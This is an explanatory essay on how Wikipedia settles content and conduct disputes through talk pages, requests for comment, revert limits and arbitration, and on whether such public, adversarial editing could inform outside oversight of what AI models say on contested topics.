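# Wikipedia's dispute resolution as a model for collective oversight of AI-generated content

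## How Wikipedia handles disputed text, and how AI answers are overseen today

Wikipedia is an online encyclopedia that volunteers write, and almost anyone can change almost any page. The English edition alone held more than 6.8 million articles in May 2024. Many cover contested topics, on which informed people disagree about the facts, their weight or the wording. Wikipedia has no editor-in-chief to rule on these disagreements. Instead, its volunteers have since 2001 developed customs, written rules and public forums for settling them, which they call dispute resolution.

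People now ask the same contested questions of AI language models, which are programs that produce text in reply to a request. The company that develops a model decides how it should handle disagreements, and the reader gets a finished answer with no public record of any argument behind it. Wikipedia is an obvious place to look for an alternative, because people with opposing views have publicly corrected each other's sentences there for more than twenty years. It is much less clear whether its methods would work on a model's output.

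### What happens to an edit

On most Wikipedia pages, a reader can rewrite a sentence and everyone sees the new version as soon as it is saved, without anyone approving it first. Some pages that attract trouble accept changes only from experienced accounts. Wikipedia keeps every saved version in the page's history, so anyone can compare two versions or restore an old one. Only a few trusted users can delete material from that history, for instance when it exposes someone's personal information.

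Any editor who dislikes the change can revert it, which means undoing all or part of it. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit is presumed to have consensus until someone disputes or reverts it. If someone revises it, the revised version is presumed to have consensus instead. Most of the encyclopedia's text is therefore presumed to have consensus because nobody has objected to it. The lack of objections is decent evidence of agreement on a busy page, but it may only mean that nobody looked if few people watch the page.

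Under the policy, an editor should respond to a first revert by trying a compromise that addresses the other person's objection. After a second, the editor should open a section on the talk page, the public discussion page attached to every article. Editors who skip this and keep overriding each other are in an edit war, which the rules forbid even if the editors explain each revert in its short edit summary.

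The people doing all this are volunteer editors, who need no credentials or appointment. Administrators, of whom the English edition has roughly 800, are volunteers whom the community trusts to block accounts, protect pages and delete articles. Three core policies govern what editors may write:

- Neutral point of view: an article must describe significant published views fairly, in proportion to their support in reliable sources.
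- Verifiability: readers must be able to check that the material comes from a reliable published source.
- No original research: editors may not add their own findings, or combine sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states.

These policies narrow what editors argue about. Two people who will never agree on who has the right to a city may still agree on which governments recognise whose claim, and on where a reader could look that up. The policies also shape how a discussion ends. Wikipedia decides by consensus, meaning the outcome best supported by policy-based argument, which is not determined by counting votes and does not require unanimity. Objections such as "I just don't like it" usually carry no weight, however many people make them.

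### One sentence on its way up

Most disagreements end on the talk page or before anyone reaches it. The rest can escalate through a series of further steps, and a dispute over the sentence "Jerusalem is the capital of Israel", in the opening of the article on the city, went through most of them. Israel claims Jerusalem as its capital and has its parliament and most of its ministries there. Palestinians also claim the city as their capital, and in 2012 most governments recognised neither claim. According to one participant, editors had tried and failed for a decade to get the sentence changed.

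Dispute resolution on Wikipedia starts on the talk page, and people must show that they have tried discussion there before they can use almost any higher forum. According to Wikipedia's dispute resolution page, an exchange of edit summaries is not enough.

If only two editors are stuck, they can next ask for a third opinion, which is non-binding advice from a neutral editor. The Jerusalem dispute involved far too many editors for that. Larger groups can go to a noticeboard, a page where editors who know a particular policy take questions about it. The neutrality noticeboard would suit a complaint that the capital sentence took Israel's side, and other noticeboards cover the reliability of sources and original research. A separate dispute resolution noticeboard offers volunteer moderators who look for a compromise. Wikipedia's guidance on this board is inconsistent. *Dispute resolution requests/Guide*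 recommends it for complex disagreements, while under the consensus policy it generally takes simple ones that moderators can resolve quickly. Editors have some freedom to choose among these venues, so the process is less orderly than the word "ladder" suggests.

The next step is a request for comment (RfC), an advertised discussion that invites uninvolved editors to help settle a stated question. A bot notifies editors who have volunteered for such discussions. In a formal close, an uninvolved editor, called the closer, reads the whole discussion and states what consensus it reached. If it reached none, the article commonly keeps the wording it had before the proposal, although disputed claims about living people are often removed. This default favours editors whose wording is already in the article, which may partly explain why the Jerusalem wording lasted so long.

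Administrators, the fourth step in dispute resolution, deal with editors' behaviour. In the Jerusalem dispute, they could block editors for edit warring, abuse or running several accounts, but they had no authority to decide whether the city is a capital.

The Arbitration Committee is the highest body in Wikipedia's dispute resolution process. This elected panel of editors, which had fifteen members in October 2025, issues binding rulings on conduct when other means have failed. It can impose penalties up to a total ban from editing.

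The Jerusalem dispute reached the committee in December 2012. The committee declined to open a full case and sent the disputed sentence back to the community for one more RfC, with better supervision. It promised to appoint three experienced outsiders to close the discussion. It then added a moderator, the editor Mr. Stradivarius, in a notice of January 12, 2013 on Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee noticeboard, *Archive 9* (2013). The notice also confirmed two earlier provisions, that administrators could sanction anyone who disrupted the process and that the result would bind everyone for three years.

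Some twenty editors signed up to prepare the RfC. The moderator had them settle the scope first, then the structure, then the questions and draft texts, and they did not reopen a point once they had decided it. Preparation ran from January into May, and the RfC lasted thirty days. The closers found consensus for one of the drafts, which replaced the flat statement about the capital with a sentence to the effect that Israelis and Palestinians both claim the city as their capital and that neither claim has wide international recognition.

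Participants then reviewed the process in Wikipedia's Jerusalem RfC discussion, *Talk:Jerusalem/2013 RfC discussion* (2013). An editor called Dailycare was happy with the result and found that the two sides had been closer than they seemed. Tariqabjotu also accepted it, but objected that a small and possibly unrepresentative group had used the preparation stage to settle matters that belonged to the wider RfC. DePiep thought the new text was evasive because it set two claims side by side and left out the annexation and the city's borders. Pgallert, one of the three closers, disclosed that they had disagreed about how to implement the winning draft. Most of the people involved considered the process a success, but hardly anyone defended its pace. It had taken about half a year of organised work to settle three opening sentences.

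### Content and conduct

The five rungs form two routes, both starting on a talk page. A content dispute is a disagreement over what an article should say, and it goes from the article's talk page to third opinions, noticeboards and RfCs. A conduct dispute is about how an editor behaves. It goes from that editor's own talk page to administrators and, rarely, to arbitration. According to the dispute resolution page, a dispute is about conduct if there would be no real disagreement once the editor stopped being disruptive.

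No official on either route is responsible for deciding whether a sentence is right. Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee kept to this limit in a March 2013 case, also recorded on its noticeboard. An editor called Doncram had been creating very short articles, known as stubs, and had fought with an administrator. The committee barred Doncram indefinitely from creating articles directly in the encyclopedia, admonished the administrator for edit warring, and forbade the two to interact. But it declined to decide the underlying question of how much content a stub needs before publication, and suggested that the community settle it through structured discussion.

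The separation is not complete. In the Jerusalem dispute the committee did not write the text, but it set up the procedure, picked the people who would judge the outcome and froze that outcome for three years, although consensus on Wikipedia can ordinarily change. Sanctions also affect content indirectly, since a banned editor cannot join later discussions. Still, the power to punish editors is largely separate from the power to choose the text, and that separation is important for anyone borrowing from Wikipedia to understand.

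### Who decides what a model says

With AI models, the developer largely holds both powers. Its staff write a model specification, a set of rules for how the model should behave, which some developers call a constitution. These documents usually ask for balance on politically divisive questions, much as Wikipedia's neutrality policy does. The company may consult outsiders on the wording, but it can revise the document without their agreement.

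In the standard training method, hired raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, following the company's guidelines. Engineers use many thousands of these choices to train a scoring program that predicts which answers raters will prefer, and then adjust the model so that its answers score higher. In some versions, another AI model does part of the rating. Disagreement among raters is normally reduced to a single score, which reflects how often people preferred one answer to another but doesn't record their reasons. A Wikipedia closer is supposed to weigh those reasons and may side with the smaller group.

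Outside testers, including academics, specialist firms and government institutes, check models for faults. Much of this testing is for dangerous capabilities, though some researchers measure political slant. The testers can publish their findings or report them to the company, but they cannot edit the model. Users can typically rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and sometimes add a comment. The company decides whether to act on this feedback.

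Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, see this concentration of control as a political problem. They object that the companies behind foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, settle basic questions about access to information and the representation of knowledge "without democratic input". In the evidence they review, attempts to involve the public have changed little. Delgado and colleagues (2023) found that most such efforts come after developers have fixed the core design, and Corbett and colleagues (2023) found that most participatory AI work informs or consults people without giving them any control. Elmqvist and colleagues are advocates from a Scandinavian tradition that gave workers a say over new machinery, and they criticize AI in general, without focusing on contested topics. They think no community process can realistically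 overcome the cost and scale of training a foundation model, so they concentrate on the systems that people build on top. If they are right, the public has a better chance of overseeing the rules a model follows and the text it produces than the training itself.

A reader who asks a model whether Jerusalem is the capital of Israel and thinks the answer slanted can object, and the model may well revise the answer to address the objection. The reader can also ask for sources, press the thumb-down button, try a competing product or complain in public. But a correction normally applies only to the conversation in which it was made, and the next person to ask gets a newly generated answer that may repeat the fault. The reader cannot see the answers other people received, or how the model's answer has changed since last year. They also cannot restore an earlier answer for everyone, call in uninvolved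 people to judge the wording, or require the company to give reasons.

Some of these differences come from company policy and could change. For example, a developer could publish its model's answers to a list of contested questions and invite comment. Other differences come from the technology. All readers of a Wikipedia article share one text, so editors can dispute specific wording and the version they settle on stays in place. A model writes its text on request, in private, and words it differently each time. Half a year of discussion over three sentences is slow but bearable when those sentences will stay at the top of a widely read article for three years. Nobody could do the same for every answer a popular model gives in a day, so people would have to object to something more lasting, such as the written rules or a published sample of answers.

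Two questions remain. Which of Wikipedia's mechanisms (open discussion, reverting edits, shared rules on neutrality and sources, elected arbitrators) could let people outside a company oversee what its models write on contested topics? And what do readers lose when text no longer goes through adversarial editing, in which people who disagree can change, challenge or remove each other's words?

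## Talk pages and requests for comment

Suppose the article on a small town reports that asthma has become more common there, and an editor adds the sentence "The cement works caused the increase." Wikipedia editors call this a bold change because the editor made it without asking anyone first. A second editor reverts it and notes in the edit summary that the sentence has no source. By custom, the first editor should now argue for the sentence on the talk page instead of putting it back. Editors call this sequence "bold, revert, discuss". It comes from an essay, which on Wikipedia means advice that the community has not adopted as a rule, but it has strong support according to another essay, *Advice on closing discussions*.

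On the talk page, the two editors should discuss sources, policy and what the article ought to cover, not whether the town should shut the cement works. Either editor can add a dispute tag to the sentence or the whole article so readers know that someone contests its accuracy or neutrality. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, if one editor stops replying, the other cannot always treat the silence as agreement.

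### What editors do on talk pages

*Life-cycle Changes in Modes of Coordination in Wikipedia Articles* found, in a small sample of articles, that most edits had no related talk-page discussion. Discussion seemed to be associated with higher quality, and in the better articles it tended to follow a period of editing without discussion.

Editors once used talk pages mainly to plan changes. Viégas, Wattenberg and colleagues (2007), in *Talk before you type*, sorted posts by purpose and found that 58.8% were requests or suggestions about what to edit. Bipat, McDonald and Zachry (2018), in *Do We All Talk Before We Type?*, applied the same categories to newer talk pages for 16 articles in each of three languages. In the 1,924 English posts, the share of requests and suggestions about editing fell to 35.1%, while 40.2% of posts fitted none of the original categories. Explicit references to Wikipedia's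 policies and guidelines dropped from 7.9% to 2.3%.

Bipat and colleagues conclude that editors have drifted from planning edits to debating the subject itself. That may be too negative, since about a quarter of the posts outside the original categories pointed to external sources, and an editor who posts a source on a disputed point is following the policies. The comparison is also loose because the articles were not a random sample and different people did the coding. The differences between languages are clearer. English editors made about 35 talk-page edits for every 100 article edits, compared with 12 in French and 6 in Spanish, so evidence from the English edition may not apply to others.

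Discussion takes time that editors could spend writing. Kittur and colleagues found in 2007 that a growing share of the work on Wikipedia went into coordination, such as discussion and procedure, and a shrinking share into the articles. Coordination also grows faster than the number of contributors. Ten times as many contributors are associated with roughly twenty times as much discussion and reverting.

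De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, collected 7,425 talk-page disputes and tried to predict from the wording which ones editors would later take to a volunteer mediator. Disputes escalated less often when editors used hedged or deferential phrases and more often when they cited policy at an opponent. The second finding is a concern for a system that settles disputes by policy, although editors may also cite policy because a dispute is already going badly. Escalation was hard to predict, and on a measure from 0 to 1, the best program scored 0.29 with the whole conversation and 0.19 with the first half. Even with half the conversation, it did better than programs that looked only for toxic or negative language in the full text, so rudeness alone is a poor guide to how an argument will end.

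In a 2022 follow-up, De Kock and colleagues ranked rebuttals from personal insults up to refutations of the opponent's argument, and found that better rebuttals were associated with more constructive outcomes. About a quarter of personal attacks drew an immediate attack in return. A weakness of both studies is that they count a dispute as constructive if it ends without a mediator, even though one side may have given up.

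### Bringing in outsiders

If the argument over the cement works stalls, any editor can open an RfC on the same talk page. The question has to be neutral, for example "Should the article state that the cement works caused the increase in asthma?" rather than "Should we let the company's friends keep hiding the truth?"

Most of the evidence on what happens next comes from Im, Zhang, Schilling and Karger (2018). They collected 7,316 RfCs opened on the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017, published them as the dataset *rfc.sql*, and interviewed ten of the people who closed RfCs most often. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) gives the full account.

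To open an RfC, an editor adds a short code to the talk page. A bot called Legobot then lists the request by topic and invites editors chosen at random from a pool of volunteers, which numbered 2,360 when the researchers counted. Participants can also post neutral notices on noticeboards and on the talk pages of related articles. They may not invite only people likely to agree with them (canvassing) or use a second account to add a voice (sock puppetry).

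A request for comment (RfC) runs for 30 days by default, though participants can end it sooner or extend it. The average RfC drew 34 comments from 12 people. About half had a polling section, where editors write "support" or "oppose" and are expected to give a reason. The largest RfC, on whether to switch on Wikipedia's new visual editing tool by default, drew 2,375 comments from 831 people.

Someone can then list the discussion on a public page for requesting a closer. Any experienced editor who has stayed out of the dispute can close it, but the closer must be an administrator if the result requires something only administrators can do, such as deleting an article. The closer puts a box around the discussion to mark it as finished and writes a statement at the top giving the result and usually the reasons. A panel of three sometimes closes discussions of very contentious questions.

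A participant who thinks the closer got it wrong normally raises it on the closer's talk page first, and can then ask others to review the closure at the administrators' noticeboard. The only available record of these reviews is a list that two editors kept by hand, with 80 entries up to mid-2017. Reviewers upheld 40% of the closures, and 25% were withdrawn, overturned or reopened. The list is probably incomplete, and people only challenge closures that look doubtful, so it does not give the overall error rate. It does show that a closer's reading is not final. Participants can also hold another RfC later, although other editors object if it comes too soon.

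### How a closer weighs arguments

According to the essay on closing, the closer's job is to describe what the participants decided. A closer who instead rules by their own opinion has cast what editors call a supervote. Editors with a view should join the discussion as participants. The essay even advises editors against closing any RfC that they notice themselves wanting to close.

Describing a decision is difficult because not all comments count equally. Arguments grounded in Wikipedia's policies carry the most weight, especially those based on a policy's central principles rather than its minor details. The closer should set aside arguments that rest on a misreading of policy or don't address the question. A comment that only endorses an earlier one carries less weight than a fuller one. It can also matter if one side has answered the other's points and received no reply.

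Suppose 24 editors respond to the RfC on the cement works. Eighteen want the sentence and six do not.

- Seven supporters compared the date the works opened with hospital figures and concluded that the works were to blame.
- Five cite a local campaigner's blog.
- Two write that everyone in town knows it.
- Four write only that they agree with the others.
- All six opponents cite a public health report, which confirmed the increase but could not establish a cause.

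The closer should find a consensus against the sentence, even though 18 of the 24 participants support it. The seven supporters who compared dates and figures drew a conclusion that none of their sources states, which breaks the ban on original research. The blog is not a reliable source, and readers cannot check what everyone in town knows. The last four supporters added no argument. The six opponents rely on a published source that addresses the exact point, and nobody has shown that they misread it. The closing statement should explain this reasoning, because the decision goes against the majority.

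If the closer kept the sentence because cement dust is a known irritant and the works were probably responsible, that would be a supervote. The argument might be correct, but it would be the closer's own.

Now suppose two medical journals publish studies, only one of which finds a link to the works. An editor opens a new RfC on whether the article's opening paragraph should mention the possible link. Eighteen editors want it there because press coverage of the town is mostly about asthma, and six think the opening would give too much prominence to a disputed finding. Both groups are now arguing from due weight, the part of the neutrality rule that sets how much space each view gets, but that rule does not settle how prominent a disputed link should be. The closer can reasonably follow the eighteen here. The number of editors on each side matters most when a policy needs interpreting, because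 it shows how experienced editors think the policy applies.

Closers differ over how much the count should matter. Six of the ten closers Im and colleagues interviewed insisted that an RfC is not a vote. Two thought the majority still mattered, and one of them said of voting that "it kind of is in a sense". The essay's very rough guide is that support between 30% and 70% usually means no consensus, and that the strength of the arguments matters more as support nears either end of that range. So a closer who goes against a large majority is doing something unusual and needs a good explanation.

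It can be hard to distinguish discounting a bad argument from casting a supervote. The closer has to judge whether a blog is reliable or whether an editor has misread a rule, and sometimes has to check the sources to do so. A closer with strong views could cite policy to reject one side's arguments and believe they were only describing the discussion. The main protections against this are that other editors can review the closure and anyone can compare the comments with the closing statement.

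### When there is no consensus

When the closer of an RfC finds the arguments evenly balanced, the usual default is to keep the earlier wording. In the first RfC on the cement works, that default would also have kept the sentence out, because it was new. If the sentence had been in the article for five years before anyone objected, the default would have been to keep it.

Wikipedia has other defaults for other kinds of dispute. If a discussion ends without consensus, an article proposed for deletion normally stays, a disputed external link is removed, and an article with a disputed title keeps its last stable one. These defaults decide many disputes, and editors who know them can tell in advance which side will prevail if there is no consensus.

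Closers also distinguish a tie from a discussion with too few participants to judge, such as one with only three. Under the consensus policy, a small group cannot override the wider community's general rules, so the regular editors of the town's article could not agree among themselves to accept the campaigner's blog.

### Why a third of requests go unanswered

Im and colleagues were able to classify 7,087 of the RfCs they collected. Closers formally closed 4,086 (58%). Editors informally ended another 672 (9%), usually because the answer was obvious or the person who asked had withdrawn the question. The remaining 2,329 (33%) went stale. People stopped commenting, nobody stated a result, and the bot eventually removed the notice.

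The share of disputes left unsettled is probably a little below a third. The researchers counted an RfC as stale whenever the bot removed the notice, and in a random sample of 40 RfCs without a formal closure, they found two where the participants had evidently agreed but left the notice up. Most of the 2,329 are still probably discussions in which people put in work and got no answer.

In 22 of the 40 discussions, someone commented on the RfC itself. In 14 of those, the complaint was that the person who started it had asked a vague question, slanted the wording or tried to recruit allies. Four discussions contained complaints about bickering, which made the thread longer and put newcomers off.

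The closers gave their own reasons for skipping an RfC. Six of the ten said they didn't know enough about the subject, and six said the discussion was too tangled to understand. Three left the most heated discussions to colleagues with more standing. Others skipped questions that seemed too trivial to be worth their time, or avoided editors they were on bad terms with. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and people cited it against the closer when they later sought a position on Wikipedia.

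The researchers also trained a program to predict which RfCs would go stale. Discussions were more likely to go stale if they were long and less likely if their participants were experienced. The program was right 75.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% for always guessing "not stale", so these factors explain only part of why RfCs go stale.

A simpler explanation is that too few people close RfCs. Of the 759 editors who had closed at least one RfC, 57% had closed just one, while the most active had closed 352. Zhang told MIT News, in *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, that there was a shortage of people willing to close the longer and more consequential discussions. RfCs that were formally closed took 46 days on average, including about 17 days of waiting for a closer after discussion had ended.

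### Do the most persistent editors win?

Critics object that this system rewards stamina, since an editor with time to answer forty comments a day may outlast those with jobs and children. Wikipedia's rules against refusing every compromise, and against raising the same issue in one forum after another until somebody gives the desired answer, suggest that editors often encounter such behavior. Closers also told the researchers that a few people replying to everyone can drive other participants away, and that they avoid such threads themselves. An RfC that goes stale favors the side that prefers the existing text, because that text stays in place.

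Participation can also be very uneven. By 2019, more than 160,000 people had taken part in Wikipedia's discussions about deleting articles, which follow a similar process, but 1,218 of them had written over half the comments. The first opinion posted in a discussion also helped predict the result, which suggests that later participants tend to follow it.

Defenders reply that an RfC is designed to break up this kind of contest. The closer should give a point no extra weight for being repeated. On average, 56.5% of the people in an RfC had never edited that talk page before. These newcomers are not necessarily neutral, since one side may have brought some of them in, but two stubborn regulars will find it harder to dominate a discussion with so many new participants.

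The reply is fairly convincing for disputes that attract many editors and a competent closer, but much weaker for the rest. Editors opened only about 87 RfCs a month in an encyclopedia of millions of articles, and a third of those went stale. When two people disagree on a page nobody else is watching, the more persistent one may well get their way. None of these studies measured how often that happens, which would require comparing how much each side wrote with whose wording survived.

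### Summaries for closers

Since closers avoid long discussions, an obvious remedy is to make those discussions easier to read. Most of the closers interviewed used nothing more advanced than a notepad, and the hardest cases took them several hours. Zhang and her colleagues built Wikum, a tool in which people summarise small branches of a discussion and then summarise the summaries, until the whole thread fits on a page. Readers can open each summary to see the comments beneath it.

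Eight experienced closers tried Wikum on real discussions. Six worked alone on threads of 45 to 139 comments and spent between 28 minutes and 2 hours 38 minutes using the tool. Two worked together on a thread of 202 comments. They found it easier to spread the work over several sittings, and the tool helped most with open-ended discussions, where they could not rely on a tally of votes. The trial was small, all the participants had volunteered, and it did not test whether the closures were better.

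People wrote the summaries in Wikum, but a language model could now draft them in seconds. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) considers what could go wrong, drawing on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors. In the first, from 2025, the editors read complex discussions unaided. In the second, they used a prototype with features built on a language model.

Besides the arguments, the editors considered the norms people cited, how the community applies those norms in practice, who was speaking, and the speakers' history with each other. Much of this is not on the discussion page, so a model given only the thread will miss it. Considering the speakers is in some tension with the principle that closers weigh arguments and not people. Still, a closer who knows that five supporters came from the same campaign, or that two editors have been feuding for years, will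 read the thread differently and probably better.

Cho and colleagues warn that a summary may reduce people to interchangeable contributors and drop the context that explains why their comments matter. They expect this loss to systematically favour people whose comments are easy for a machine to interpret. They also warn of false consensus. A summariser keeps the points it rates as important, so it may drop a minority objection that is badly phrased or unusual and make the group look more united than it was. In the cement works RfC, the summary "broad support, with some concerns about sourcing" would describe the headcount accurately but hide the objection that ought to decide the result.

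Cho and colleagues propose letting software find, rank and connect material, with links back to the original comments, while a person interprets the discussion and writes the closing statement. This is sensible but may not be enough. A tired closer with 300 comments to read will be tempted to rely on the summary, and choosing what goes into that summary is already part of the closer's job. They argue for a design but do not measure how often AI summaries mislead closers, so the size of the risk is unknown. A fair test would give several closers the same discussions, with and without summaries, and compare their results.

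### What the process depends on

Taking 46 days over the cement works is bearable, as the half year on Jerusalem was, because the text lasts. The closing statement helps preserve it. When a new editor raises the question two years later, others can point to the earlier discussion and ask what has changed.

The argument also has to be public, because a closer can weigh only the comments posted in the discussion, and anyone reviewing the closer's decision needs to read the same comments. The consensus policy therefore excludes agreements that editors reach by email or in private chats.

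Finally, the same people have to come back. An account's years of edits give others some basis for judging whether its owner is neutral enough to close a discussion, and whether it is somebody's second account. Editors who expect to meet again next month also have a reason to concede a point gracefully. But long memories can discourage people from closing discussions at all, as the closer who made enemies of two factions learned.

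## Reverts, edit wars and the limits on them

A second editor removed the sentence blaming the cement works for the town's asthma, so the editor who wrote it had to argue for it. If the sentence had stayed, its author would have had little reason to defend it.

Finding a source and writing a sentence for Wikipedia may take an hour, while reverting it takes a click and, by custom, a few words of explanation. Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) point out in *Don't Bite the Newbies* that fixing an unwanted edit takes less effort than making one. Any editor can therefore block a change, at least temporarily, and whoever wants it then has to persuade others. By 2010 about 10% of all edits were reverts. In 2009 alone editors made nearly 900,000 reverts, not counting those that removed vandalism or undid the editor's own work.

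The veto is as easy to use for a bad reason as for a good one, so the manager of the cement works could remove a well-sourced sentence with one click. The veto is also temporary, because the editor who added the sentence can restore it with another click. The two can keep reverting each other without either having to give reasons.

### The three-revert rule

Wikipedia's best-known limit on edit warring is the three-revert rule, which dates from 2004 and reportedly halved the number of reverts. Under Wikipedia's edit warring policy, an editor must not make more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Any edit that reverses all or part of someone else's work counts, even if the editor retypes the old wording, and the reverts do not have to concern the same sentence. Several reverts count as one if nobody else edits in between. The limit applies to the person, so opening a second account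 does not allow three more reverts.

Suppose the first editor adds the asthma sentence at 9:00 on Monday. The second editor removes it at 10:00, 13:00 and 18:00, and each time the first puts it back an hour later. Both have now made three reverts, because restoring the sentence reverses its removal. If the second editor removes it again that evening, or undoes somebody's change to the town's population figure, that is a fourth revert and breaks the rule. A fourth revert at 10:05 on Tuesday, just outside the 24 hours, would usually count as edit warring too.

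Wikipedia's policy describes the three-revert rule as a limit and "not an entitlement", because if editors were entitled to three reverts a day, a disputed sentence could stay up only because the editor removing it had to revert first and so ran out first. Administrators can block people for edit warring even if they made fewer than three reverts or were right about the disputed text. Someone who makes the same revert once a day for a week may be edit warring without coming near the daily limit.

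Some reverts are exempt because leaving the text in place would do more harm than the fighting. An editor may go past three to remove:

- obvious vandalism, such as blanking a page or adding insults
- clear copyright violations, unambiguous spam and material that is illegal in the United States
- libellous, biased or badly sourced claims about living people
- edits by people whom the community has banned.

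Editors may also undo their own edits and tidy their own user pages. The exemption for vandalism is narrow. A well-meant edit is not vandalism even if it slants an article, and under Wikipedia's disruptive editing guideline, editors should not break the rule even to undo disruptive edits. The exemption for material about living people is more open to dispute, because editors can disagree about whether a source is poor. The policy advises them to consider taking such cases to a noticeboard instead of relying on the exemption.

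A per-person limit on reverts favors the larger side. Three allies can make nine reverts a day, while a lone opponent can make only three. The policy treats this partly as a benefit, since a revert by another editor who independently reached the same view is a sign of consensus. That doesn't hold if the allies arranged the revert beforehand. When the community's newspaper, the Signpost, asked editors about the policy in 2009, FT2 listed "team tagging" among the tactics used in edit wars. Dank's *Discussion Report and Miscellaneous Articulations* also reports that IronDuke doubted administrators would spot complicated edits mixed in with plain reverts, and thought the policy worked against editors acting in good faith.

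### Blocks and page protection

People, rather than software, enforce the three-revert rule. Someone has to report the edit war on a noticeboard, where an administrator checks the page's history and decides whether to warn or block the people involved. A first block commonly lasts 24 hours, and later ones tend to be longer. An editor who broke the rule by mistake can often avoid a block by undoing their last revert. Administrators should consider the behaviour of every side, and they should not normally use their powers in a dispute they have joined. In contentious topics, the Arbitration Committee can lower the limit to one revert a day.

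A block stops one person from editing. An administrator can also protect a page, which temporarily limits editing to more experienced editors or to administrators. Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found that protection most commonly lasted 7 or 30 days. A 30-day protection would cover an entire RfC. The edit warring policy recommends requesting protection rather than joining in with another revert. HereToHelp, another editor in the Signpost's report, also thought protection was often the better strategy, because a rigid count of reverts makes both sides "store their aggression and feel mistreated".

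Protection is unfair in its own way, because it keeps whichever version was on the page when the administrator locked it, even though the administrator has not judged that version to be better. Readers see it for a week or a month, and the side that prefers it has less reason to compromise. Editors complain about this so predictably that Wikipedia has a humorous page about it called "The Wrong Version".

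### How many articles people fight over

Because Wikipedia saves every version of a page, researchers can measure edit wars without reading the text. Yasseri, Sumi and colleagues did this in *Dynamics of conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), using a measure from their earlier work. They compared digital fingerprints of the saved versions and counted a revert whenever a later version exactly matched an earlier one. A plain count of reverts would have been misleading because editors routinely revert vandals, so the researchers looked for mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other on the same article.

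Each mutually reverting pair gets a score, which is the number of edits that the less active of the two has made to the article. A veteran with 900 edits who fights a vandal with 2 adds only 2 points. Two veterans who fight each other add hundreds. The measure, M, is then:

M = number of mutually reverting editors × sum of the pairs' scores, leaving out the highest-scoring pair

Suppose five editors of an article have been in mutual reverts, in three pairs:

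| Pair | Edits each has made to the article | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 900 and 300 | 300 |
| Dina and Emil | 80 and 50 | 50 |
| Ana and Carl | 900 and 20 | 20 |

The highest score, Ana and Ben's 300, is excluded. The other two add up to 70, and 5 × 70 gives an M of 350. Including Ana and Ben would have raised M to 1,850, above the threshold of 1,000 for calling an article controversial. The researchers chose that threshold by comparing M with people's judgements of sample articles. Leaving out the top pair keeps a feud between two people from making the article look contested.

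In January 2010, about 12,000 of the English edition's 3.2 million articles had an M above 1,000, and fewer than 100 were above a million. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* cites an independent study that found M among the most reliable measures for very controversial articles. M probably misses some milder disputes. Wikipedia's rule counts partial reverts, while M counts only exact restorations, so two editors who keep rewording each other's sentence may not raise it at all. M also hardly ever falls, so an article that has been peaceful for years keeps the score from its old edit wars.

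Yasseri and colleagues found that controversial articles followed one of three patterns:

- Consensus: fighting builds up, peaks and dies away, and M levels off.
- Temporary consensus: wars and quiet periods alternate, sometimes because new editors arrive who dislike the settled version. In a sample of 44 articles on well-established facts and concepts, about 1,300 edits separated one war from the next.
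- Never-ending war: the article does not settle even for a while.

Most of the controversial articles either reached consensus or never settled. All those with an M above one million never settled. "Consensus" here means that editors stopped reverting each other, which could also happen because one side gave up.

Usually only a few editors do most of the fighting. In many articles, the five pairs who fought hardest accounted for more than half of M. The fighting was less concentrated in never-ending wars, because new editors kept replacing those who left. The subjects of edit wars also vary by language. *Computational Sociology of Humans and Machines; Conflict and Collaboration* (2024), which looks back on about 4.7 million reverts in 13 language editions, describes unusual controversy over sex and sexuality in the Czech edition and over football in the Spanish one. Religion and politics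 were contentious in all 13.

Experience seems to protect an editor's work only on calmer subjects. *Global Patterns of Knowledge* (2025) covers editing from 2001 to 2024 in more than 150 languages. The most active editors were less likely to have their edits reverted on science and cooking, but more likely on conspiracy theories and other controversial subjects, perhaps because the people who edit those pages most are the ones fighting over them.

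Yasseri and colleagues also concluded that talk pages do not dampen edit wars. Their main evidence is that articles with a higher M tend to have longer talk pages, but this proves little because people who disagree more also argue more. From reading selected discussions, they got the more troubling impression that debates rarely ended on their merits and more often stopped because outsiders stepped in, people were exhausted or one side clearly outnumbered the other. They did not count outcomes, but this impression supports the complaint that editors win arguments through stamina.

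### What reverts cost newcomers

Being reverted can discourage an editor. Halfaker and colleagues compared 200,000 reverted edits with 200,000 that were not reverted, each by a different editor and excluding vandalism. In the following week, the reverted editors became less active and the others became more active. Eight weeks later, the reverted editors were also less likely to be editing at all. Those with more than a year's experience returned to their normal activity within two weeks, but those in their first month took more than four. Reverts by veterans discouraged people more than reverts by newer editors.

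The editors who stayed seemed to learn from being reverted. The chance that their later edits would be reverted fell by about 4 percentage points, from a starting level of 11%. Some of that drop came from caution, since they also changed fewer words at a time. The researchers therefore counted how many words each editor added and how many later versions those words survived. By that measure, reverted editors produced more lasting work on average than the others, even when the average included those who had quit. The study was not an experiment, and it used survival as a stand-in for quality, so a newcomer who had learned to avoid contentious subjects would also score well.

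The long-term effect on the community looks worse. The number of active editors on the English Wikipedia peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then declined. In *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) checked whether newcomers had become worse. Volunteers graded samples of newcomers by their first edits, without knowing when the edits were made. The share who were at least trying to help had held steady since 2006. But between early 2006 and early 2007, the share of these well-meaning newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

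Those percentages come from only about 80 well-meaning newcomers in each half-year, so the size of the change is uncertain. A separate analysis of 100,000 newcomers of all kinds also linked early reverts to leaving. But newcomers' chances of staying fell over the years even after the researchers accounted for reverts, so reverts are probably one of several causes of the decline.

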